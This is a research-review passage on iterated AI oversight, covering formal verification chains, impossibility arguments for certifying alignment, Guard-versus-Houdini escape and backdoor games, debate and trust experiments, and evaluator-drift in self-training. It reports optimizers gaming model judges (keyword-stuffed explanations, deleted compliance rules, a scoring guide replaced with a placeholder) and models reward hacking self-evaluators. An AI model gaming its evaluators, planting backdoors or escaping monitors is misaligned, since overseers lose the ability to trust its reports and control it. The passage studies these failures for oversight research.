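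A series of proof systems can grow stronger at each step instead of weaker. The first theory, T₀, is ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the statement that T₀ is consistent, and T₂ is T₁ plus the statement that T₁ is consistent. Each theory proves something that the previous one could not. A theory called T_ω combines all the finite stages, and the process can continue from there with T_ω₊₁. Alan Turing studied these progressions in 1939, and Solomon Feferman extended the work in 1962.

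For any true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for each number, Turing proved that some progression of theories, each adding an axiom about the one before, proves the statement by stage ω + 1. Feferman used a stronger axiom, roughly that whatever the previous theory proves is true, and showed that progressions of this kind prove every true statement of arithmetic.

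The phrase "some progression" is an important qualification. Combining infinitely many theories requires a program that lists them, and different programs give different theories. Turing's program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while checking P for 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it finds a number without P, it instead lists the theory one stage above the combined theory. The combined theory would then contain the statement of its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. T₀ can prove that a number without P would have this result. The next stage adds the axiom that the combined theory is consistent, so it proves that the program never finds a counterexample and therefore that every number has P.

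Confirming that this program lists the theories properly requires knowing that it never finds a counterexample, which is what the progression was supposed to prove. No program can distinguish proper lists from improper ones in general, so the knowledge has to come from whoever chooses the path.

Adding consistency statements does not repair an unsound starting theory either. Suppose someone adds to T₀ the false statement that T₀ is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, the resulting theory is still consistent, though unsound. Adding the statement that this new theory is consistent produces a contradiction, because if the new theory is consistent, so is T₀. In iterated oversight, developers take a similar step whenever they trust an evaluator whose reliability the previous evaluator could not establish, so they need other grounds for that trust.

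### Milawa

A chain of verified successors exists for theorem provers, programs that find and check formal proofs. A prover strong enough to be useful is usually too complicated for people to verify by reading its code. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) addresses this with Milawa, a prover made up of eleven proof checkers. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps of its logic and is simple enough for people to examine. Level 11 can apply a series of proof strategies as a single step. *Milawa*, a page from the ACL2 theorem prover project, describes using the first checker to verify the second, the second to verify the third, and so on.

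Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof of the new one's fidelity, meaning that every formula with a proof the new checker accepts also has a Level 1 proof. Level 2 can turn "(A or B) or C" into "A or (B or C)" in one step, while Level 1 needs eight. The fidelity proof shows that such shortcuts never lead to a formula that Level 1 could not have reached.

Löb's theorem does not block this, because fidelity concerns what Level 1 can prove rather than what is true. Level 1 therefore never has to prove its own soundness. Davis built the rule for switching proof checkers into Milawa's kernel, the 1,700-line program at its core, and someone outside the system had to establish that the kernel was sound.

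In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) used HOL4, a separate prover with a more expressive logic, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its kernel follows that logic, and that the underlying machine code runs the kernel correctly. They found no errors that would let Milawa prove a falsehood, but they found two minor bugs that many careful readers had missed. One allowed definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both bugs were in Davis's dissertation as well as in the code.

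The intermediate levels were necessary because a Level 1 proof of Level 11's fidelity would have been too large to construct. Even the Level 1 proof for Level 2 was 1.7 gigabytes. Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one moderately difficult proof. Checking it took almost nine hours at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11. Their attempt to build a Level 1 version failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The whole sequence involves 13,563 theorems and takes five days to run on the verified machine code.

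Davis used Level 11 to find the fidelity proofs before there was any reason to trust it, then translated them into steps that the lower levels could check. If Level 11 had made a mistake, the check would have failed. Developers hope for something similar from automated alignment research, where an untrusted model does the difficult work and a trusted evaluator only has to judge whether it is right.

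This was possible mainly because the specification was exact and never changed. A formula is provable if Level 1 accepts a proof of it, and Davis verified every later checker against that definition rather than against its predecessor, so small departures could not add up. The logic was also simple enough to match the programming language closely and weak enough for HOL4 to prove it sound. Even so, Milawa and its verified runtime took about four person-years, and Davis and Myreen expect a mainstream prover to be considerably harder. People still have to trust HOL4, the operating system, the hardware and the definitions in the final theorem.

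Developers of general-purpose AI have no counterpart to Level 1's definition of provability. Milawa's eleven levels all prove the same formulas, and the later ones only make the proofs shorter, whereas iterated oversight is meant to produce evaluators that can judge work their predecessors could not.

### Two arguments that certification is impossible

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that a chain of certificates, one for each version of a self-modifying system, never guarantees that the system will stay safe. The argument uses Rice's theorem (1953). If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

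In the paper, self-modification is a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour. The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under the rule. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule will preserve its status as safe or unsafe.

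Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain so. This does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and self-modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that predicts this for every program known to be safe is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether a program is safe before it modifies itself.

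The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the new version stops answering from the first input on which the old version answered 1. A safe program then stays safe only if it never outputs 1, and no algorithm can decide that for every safe program.

The paper extends the argument to towers of supervisors, in which each AI checks the one below, and names iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as examples. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some violations, while one strong enough to detect them all is itself a general system that needs a supervisor. The top supervisor therefore remains uncertified, no matter how many levels are added.

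This theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself in ways that can make it unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervisors must be as expressive as the systems they check, but gives no reason why they must also change. Level 1 of Milawa, a fixed program, verified a more powerful checker by examining a proof about that checker's definition. The weak supervisors in Gumbau Mezquita's paper, by contrast, can only watch what a system does on a limited set of inputs.

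If the first version is safe, and developers install each new version only after certifying it with a sound proof of safety, then every installed version is safe by the induction that Leike and colleagues described, though the process may stall. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply when developers permit only a small, fixed set of modifications. Scrivens's verifier imposed a restriction of this kind by accepting only small changes around a safe network. Still, people had to trust HOL4 on other grounds, and they would have to trust whatever is at the top of a tower of AI supervisors in the same way.

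Gumbau Mezquita also considers evaluators that run a finite, predictable set of tests in each round and pass every model that does well on them. For any such evaluator, the paper constructs a series of models that all pass but behave badly on every other input. Random tests would expose models this bad, but not models that misbehave only on rare inputs.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) derives a trilemma from two barriers. No procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A complete procedure never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some power of the system's size.

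Checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-hard, so no efficient method gets every case right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete method, however slow. Agarwal notes that current language models, with their fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, fall under the NP-hardness result instead. That result concerns the worst case, so a method could still be fast on many of the networks that developers build.

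The statistical barrier is that a tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so tests that miss this gap cannot distinguish them. But a verifier that can read the threshold can simply compare it with 0.05. The proof assumes that the verifier has access only to outputs, although Agarwal's definition gives it access to the system itself.

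Agarwal's own experiment uses a verifier that calculates intervals from the weights of a small network, as interval analysis does for a program, to show that the output stays above a safe limit. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the area where the limit applied, and was inconclusive on regions covering 64% or more. Agarwal attributes the inconclusive results to the statistical barrier, but the verifier was not sampling inputs. Precision loss is a likelier explanation. The output may also have fallen below the limit in some places, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points.

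The trilemma holds without the statistical barrier, because the computational one is enough. As Agarwal points out, it still allows a sound and tractable verifier that rejects some safe systems, and Astrée is such a verifier for aircraft software. Rice's theorem likewise applies only to a verifier that must give the right verdict on every program. Davis did not need a verifier that general, because he designed each level of Milawa along with the argument for its fidelity. But developers do not design a trained model's behaviour step by step in this way.

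## Experiments that measure oversight without further training

Researchers can measure how often an evaluator succeeds even when nobody can prove that it is sound. In the simplest experiments, one trained model oversees another, and researchers count the failures. The models learn nothing between rounds, so these experiments measure a single round, and any figure for a whole series has to be calculated.

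### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to escape it. They had 14 language models play both roles in four games:

- **Mafia** is a party game in which five villagers, the Guards, try to work out which player is secretly the mafia. The mafia player, the Houdini, eliminates somebody each night, and the survivors vote each day on whom to remove.
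- In **Debate**, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question and the Guard picks the answer it thinks is right.
- In **Backdoor Code**, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In **Wargames**, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

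Each model received two ratings per game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini, because a model may be better at one role than the other. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

Engels and colleagues then asked how skill at each game depends on general ability, which they measured by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected three phases. Models below some level of ability cannot play at all, so their game ratings stay flat. Above that level, game ratings rise in a straight line with ability, then flatten again once models have nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. All three phases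 appeared in a simple counting game. In the oversight games, the team fitted a straight line wherever the data did not justify a plateau.

The slopes of these lines differed between games. In Mafia both roles improved with general ability, and Guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames Guards improved while Houdinis stayed roughly level. In Backdoor Code the Houdinis started well behind but improved faster than Guards, because more capable Houdinis were better at programming and so more likely to produce a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder for Guards to find, so the Houdinis' steeper slope is less bad for oversight than it looks.

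### Many small steps or one large one

Engels and colleagues call their version of iterated oversight nested scalable oversight. When a Guard beats a somewhat stronger model, that model becomes the next Guard, and the process repeats until the series reaches its target. The total success rate is the product of the rounds' success rates.

Take a target that is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability but only its equal at the game, and suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. The formula then gives these results:

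| Rounds | General gap in each round | Chance of winning each round | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% |

Two rounds beat one because the first Guard faces an easier opponent, but further rounds raise the overall chance of failure. In this example, a Houdini with the same general ability as its Guard is 400 points worse at the game and still wins about 9% of the time. Adding rounds narrows the ability gap between each Guard and its Houdini, which lowers the chance of failure in each round towards 9% but never below it, and each added round is another chance to fail.

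Smaller steps therefore make iterated oversight safer only if the chance of error per round shrinks faster than the gap. Halving the gap doubles the number of rounds, so if the chance of error per round also halved, the total risk would stay about the same. If it fell to a quarter, the total risk would about halve.

Engels and colleagues work out the best number of rounds in two extreme cases, again with both slopes at 1. When the game heavily favours the Guard, the best step is about 174 points of general ability. When Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal ability, a single round is always best. In that case, with a 400-point gap, one round succeeds 9% of the time and two rounds succeed less than 6% of the time.

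### What the fitted lines predict

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines and the best number of rounds for each game to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points above the first Guard. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

The Debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses gets a single debate right half the time. Nesting can add little in Debate because the Houdinis' ratings barely rise with ability. The first Guard therefore faces almost as hard an opponent in a small step as in a large one, and later rounds can only lower the overall success rate. The estimate also rests on only 20 questions from one dataset. On another dataset, more capable judges did hardly any better than weaker ones.

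All four estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is wider than the whole range the team tested. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) shows how a fit over a short range can mislead in a related problem, predicting how the effort needed to correct a model's faults grows with the model's size. If that effort is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models understates its growth in large ones, because the fastest-growing term can be too small to notice at first. Game ratings are a different quantity, but a straight line fitted to 14 models could miss a similar change.

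The models are also old, since Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave, and a model with its own hidden objective may act differently. Multiplying the success rates assumes that rounds fail independently, and the team acknowledges that dependence between rounds could make errors compound or fade.

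More importantly for iterated oversight, the calculation also assumes that a model that loses to the Guard becomes a trustworthy Guard for the next round. Catching a model in a lie does not make it honest. A developer would have to retrain or replace it and then establish that the result was safe, and none of the four games includes that step.

If the slopes are taken at face value, the formula can be extended to very long series, though the following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that Guards and Houdinis are evenly matched at the starting level, that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a Guard's rating but only half a point to a Houdini's, and that each new model is 100 points more capable than the last. The Guard then wins the first round 43% of the time and the tenth 91% of the time. The failure rates fall fast enough to have a finite sum, so the chance of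 never failing stays above zero. But the early rounds are so risky that this chance is only 2.3% after ten rounds and levels off at about 1.7%.

If the slopes were equal, the failure rate would never fall, and eventual failure would be certain. The same is true if both ratings reach a plateau, which the three-phase model predicts for sufficiently capable players. So a Guard that improves faster than its opponents over the tested range is encouraging only if it keeps doing so. A blog post also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports that success rates in the team's games fall to about zero beyond a rating gap of roughly 1,000 points, although in the paper the success rate for Debate levels off near 50%.

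### Newer tests of debate

Nobody appears to have repeated all four games with 2026 models, but several groups have tested debate, and their results help explain when a second model improves an evaluator.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model answer a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a version in which the strong model argued for its own answer and there was no critic. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones barely changed. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument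 added no measurable benefit.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge trusted it without good reason and did less of its own work. In one of these pairings, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they show that adding a trusted model does not always strengthen an evaluator and may lead it to drop a check it was already making.

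People seem to gain more from debate than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, and had about half the judges start with a mistaken belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise when a single model argued for one answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Those two models also had much less room for improvement than the people did.

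Larger panels of AI judges did no better. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed on mixed panels. Panels of copies of one model can therefore agree on a wrong answer that some members originally rejected, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

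The best format may also depend on how much weaker the judge is than the candidate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. This beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate with two stronger judges. The comparison covers only one pair of advising models. If the result holds more widely, a developer could not assume that the best format in the first round would remain the best as the gap between judge and candidate changed.

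### Trust as a drop in checking

The judges that stopped checking did so as soon as a critic gave feedback. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures how trust builds over repeated encounters.

Four agents play a series of escape games. Each knows the solution to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes when one agent volunteers a password made up of all four answers. An agent can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. Volunteering a wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is a script whose errors Chen controls. The others never see the script's answers directly, so they have to infer a mistake from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death.

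Some models check more than others by temperament. Chen therefore compares each model with a version of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games, and counts a drop in checking below that baseline as trust. The average numbers of checks per game were:

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
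| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When the partner was always right, the first four models reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85%, usually within a few games. Their stated reason was the partner's track record. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checking less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

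Chen reports that for Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, trust returns more slowly after a failure than it forms with a clean record. After a failure, Gemini checked as much on average as it did without memory, even though its partner made no mistakes in the next ten games. But Sonnet checked as little on average after an early failure as it did without one.

Slow recovery may reflect reasonable updating on evidence rather than bias. Suppose an observer with no prior information estimates a partner's reliability as (successes + 1)/(games + 2), a standard rule for this situation. Three successes in a row bring the estimate to 80%. If the first game is a failure, the estimate takes seven later successes to reach 80%, because the failure still counts. Chen accepts that agents may partly be updating this way, but argues that the timing of failures matters more than this rule allows.

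Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's puzzle when the partner failed in games 1 and 2, but 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus the shares were 53% and 37%. If the agents only counted failures, the two shares would be the same, and if they gave more weight to recent games, the share would be higher after failures in games 1 and 5. Chen's explanation is that the agents carry a running summary from game to game, and two failures in a row easily fit a story that the partner is unreliable.

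The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Clustering the failures changed whom the agents checked but had little effect on how often. Sonnet averaged 2.1 checks a game under both schedules, and Opus averaged 2.2 under one and 2.3 under the other. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus directed only 27% of its checks at the partner, a smaller share than when the failures were spread out. However, that average includes the three games before the first failure.

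Chen's experiment comes closest of these to observing convergence. The runs with a reliable partner continued until behaviour settled, with most models doing little checking. The runs with failures stopped after 11 games, which is too few to tell whether an early failure only delays trust or makes the agents settle into permanent suspicion.

The agents reasonably settled on a low rate of checking because their partner was reliable. The script followed a fixed schedule, so it could not wait for the checks to stop before misbehaving. The developers in the "Trust or Check?" model have the same limitation. The agents could also tell when a password was wrong, because the result was visible and fatal, unlike that of a successful deception.

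Hesitation is also dangerous in the game. GPT-5.1, which checked least, had the highest score in all six schedules of partner failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, and 99% of its agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring maximum checking is not a safety policy. That follows where delay is dangerous, but delay has different consequences for a developer who can postpone a release.

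Asking models whom they trust is a poor substitute for observing what they check, though it would take less effort. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared models' answers to a psychological questionnaire about trust with their willingness to invest money with a partner and to be persuaded by it. The correlation between stated trust and behaviour ranged from small to strongly negative. The models were also easier to persuade after a few turns of friendly conversation, even when the arguments were the same, so this kind of trust can grow without any record of good work.

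### How much checking is enough

A fall in checking may be sensible or reckless, and Chen's measure alone is not enough to determine which. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which the best choice can be calculated exactly. In each one, a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, test its work, help it or take over. The rules give the partner's chances of error and the cost of every action, so a test is worthwhile only if its result could improve a later decision by more than the test costs.

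GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios. The other six models did so in 56% to 82% of them, and often bought tests they did not need. In 32 scenarios where testing was not worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, more than half of the unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have changed what the model should do next.

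Models could also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In one scenario, the cheapest option was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a pay-for-performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini instead bought the pay-for-performance contract after a success and a more expensive guarantee after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

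At least one current model can therefore check near-optimally when it is given the failure rate. An overseer of a new and more capable model would have to estimate that rate from the same checks it is deciding whether to make, so the fewer it makes, the less evidence it has about whether it can safely stop checking.

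## Training experiments with fixed and changing evaluators

When developers train a model on an evaluator's verdicts, the model can learn the evaluator's mistakes and carry them into later rounds. The evaluator stays fixed in some experiments and changes along with the model in others. Nearly all these experiments measured performance, such as the share of maths problems a model gets right, so they bear on safety by analogy. An evaluator that comes to approve wrong maths answers might also come to approve an unsafe model.

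### Where a fixed verifier leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the developer retrains the model on only the accepted items. The verifier, which can be a person or a stronger model, never changes.

The mathematical analysis covers linear regression, but an example with a single number shows the idea. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and measurements of it vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier uses a slightly wrong value, 11, and accepts any measurement within 2 of it, from 9 to 13. A model that starts with the correct estimate generates many artificial measurements centred on 10. The verifier rejects far more low ones than high ones, so the rest average 10.28, which becomes the model's new estimate. Later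 rounds move the estimate to 10.47, then 10.60, and on towards 11, where the verifier rejects equal numbers on both sides and the estimate stops moving.

In the general case, each round applies a contraction and adds some random noise. Write θₙ for the model's estimate after *n* rounds and θ_c for the centre of what the verifier accepts, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". They prove that, for a suitable choice of inputs, there is a number ρ between 0 and 1 such that

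average of ‖θₙ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ⁿ × (average of ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖²) + noise

The first term on the right shrinks to zero, so the starting estimate eventually stops mattering. If the number of accepted items per round grows without limit, the noise also goes to zero and the estimate converges to θ_c, whether or not θ_c is the true value.

A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same limit. If the verifier in the example accepted only measurements within 1.5 of 11, the first round would take the estimate to 10.49 instead of 10.28. In the linear recursion for errors that carry over, k is below 1 here and the limit equals the verifier's own error. Without a verifier, k would be 1, so the estimate would have no value to converge to and noise would accumulate from round to round.

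What a developer sees depends on how biased the verifier is:

- With an unbiased verifier, the estimate converges to the truth. This takes repeated rounds, even with unlimited generated data.
- With a mildly biased verifier, the estimate can improve at first and then level off or get worse. A model trained on little real data starts with a noisy estimate, and filtering removes noise faster than it adds bias. Later there is little noise left to remove, but the bias keeps growing.
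- With a strongly biased verifier, the model ends up worse than it started.

The middle case is the most likely in practice, and a developer who watched only its early rounds would have no reason to stop.

Yi and colleagues ran a 60-round regression with a verifier whose centre was a distance of 1 from the truth. The estimates converged to the verifier's centre, and did so sooner with a stricter verifier. With an unbiased verifier, filtered retraining consistently beat unfiltered retraining.

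They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A second network, the verifier, was trained to tell real digits from generated ones and kept the most realistic 10% for each digit. They measured quality with FID, which compares generated images with real ones as a group and is lower when the two groups are more alike. The best generator reached an FID of 21.17, against 17.56 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality fell severely. However, the strongest verifier had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the generator was recovering information that the verifier already had. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

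In the last test, a small language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds. In each round, a filter kept the one-eighth of the model's summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Scores rose and then levelled off, while a version without filtering stayed around its starting score. The filter used the same measure as the final test, so this experiment shows the effect of a nearly ideal verifier, not a biased one.

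These experiments measured estimation error, image quality and word overlap. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes a single true answer, which may not exist for language. If the result carried over to safety training, the final model would be only as safe as the verifier's standard required, no matter how carefully the developer chose the seed.

### Tuning an agent against a judge

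The verifier in the regression has one simple error, but a model judge may have many unknown errors, and an automated search for higher scores can find them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of such searches on agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code. One model rewrote an agent's instructions, another judged the results, and the system kept changes that scored well.

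Wahi writes that "an optimizer converges to the decision boundary of whatever grades it". In one case, the judge compared the agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's reasons. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain keywords, and the search found instructions that made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying faulty clauses.

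Errors elsewhere in the evaluator had similar effects. A data-loading fault marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the judge counted the report as a false alarm, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

In another case, a model trying to improve a judge of code quality replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores, so the program filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's own scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program adopted the change. Only a human audit caught the problem.

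Four successive rewrites of the scoring guide did not raise the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores, which ranged from 42.6% to 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. People had scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on those scores had supplied the reference scores for the other 39, so the gain is mostly closer agreement with another model.

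Wahi's evidence comes from single runs on small test suites and concerns accuracy in professional work. Deleting the tax rules is closer to a safety failure than an arithmetic error would be, because the agent lost a rule it was meant to enforce while its measured performance improved.

### Judges that learn alongside the model

If a fixed judge limits what a model can learn, one remedy is to keep training the judge. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three models together: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. The Solver gets more reward when its answers score well, and the Challenger gets more when they score badly.

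The Judge also needs something to learn from, and its own scores would only reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead gave it pairs of answers in which they expected one to be better because of how the models had produced it:

- They ranked the Solver's answer above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer well.
- They ranked an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt. This borrows the central idea of iterated amplification.

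The full system's scores improved through all ten rounds. With a frozen Judge, scores rose almost as fast for the first three rounds and then levelled off, which Chu and colleagues attribute to the Judge's inability to keep separating good answers from bad. The version with the frozen Judge still gained 7.8 points on tasks with checkable answers, compared with 9.5 for the full system. On open-ended tasks, where more depends on the Judge, it gained 6.8 points, compared with 11.2.

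The rankings were not always right. Chu and colleagues asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers in each pair. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% by the end. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, and less than half the time until the fourth, because the Solver could not yet solve the subtasks reliably. For three rounds, these pairs, which were half of the method, taught the Judge mostly wrong preferences. The figure later rose to 70% to 80%. Despite the early errors, dropping the pairs with assembled answers lowered the final scores more than dropping the other pairs did.

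Information from outside the loop entered in two places, although the full title describes self-evolution from "zero data". The Judge started as a reward model already trained to predict which answers people prefer. The team also stopped each run when its benchmark scores began to fall. The benchmarks measured only performance, and AI models grade the open-ended ones, so a style that AI judges generally score highly could have raised the scores without improving the answers.

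Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, found no lasting benefit from training one small set of weights both to write programs and to compare or repair programs the model had already written. A control version was trained only to write programs. In both versions, automatic tests determined the reward.

After five rounds, the outputs of the version with two jobs differed from the original model's about 34 times as much as the control's did, by a standard measure. Its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59.3% in the first round to 69.6% in the sixth, but its success rate on a separate set of 164 problems fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4% at the end. The programs in its training updates shrank from 185 tokens (words or parts of words) to 86, possibly because comparing programs had trained it to give one-token answers. Practice at repairs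 did not help either, as the model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 afterwards.

This was a single run of a small model, and the score on the separate problems fell by about four problems, which could be chance. The version with two jobs also took more training steps. The drift is much clearer, but it probably comes more from sharing weights than from a changing evaluator, because the tests that set the reward never changed and the model's own comparisons never affected the reward. J-Zero kept its Judge in a separate model, and Batjargal and Tomuro suggest a similar separation for code.

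### Training on majority votes

A model can also act as its own evaluator. In the simplest version, which needs no judge or known correct answers, the model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of such methods, describes how this training can improve a model at first and then make it collapse.

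*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a collapse in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up answering "1" to nearly every maths question. The votes were then almost unanimous, so the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1.

Once a wrong answer leads the vote, training makes it more common, which increases its lead in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a self-reinforcing loop. A leading correct answer gains in the same way, so unanimous agreement on either answer is a fixed point, and the early votes largely determine which one the model reaches. Because the same weights answer every question, the model can also easily make every vote unanimous by giving the same answer to all of them. If the questions were independent, it would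 instead settle on the majority answer to each one, whether right or wrong.

Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, and those are the questions where people most need help with oversight. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on competition maths problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. The model's answers became steadily more consistent, and its accuracy fell to zero. Sampling more answers to each question makes the vote less noisy, but it can't correct a majority that is wrong to begin with.

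*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested training on fixed votes, all supplied in advance by an earlier version of the model. Training became much more stable because the model could no longer change the target by changing its own answers, and performance was about the same as with fresh votes. Other safeguards discard uncertain votes or intervene when correct answers start to disappear. These reduce the problem, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

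### What an anchor does

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) replaced the vote with the model's own judgment of its answer. The model solved a school maths problem, then read its solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?" The higher the probability it assigned to the reply "Yes", the higher its reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers.

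With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made the evaluator more likely to accept wrong answers.

Using several evaluators did not prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models from different families, and the model being trained found ways of writing that most of them approved. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots.

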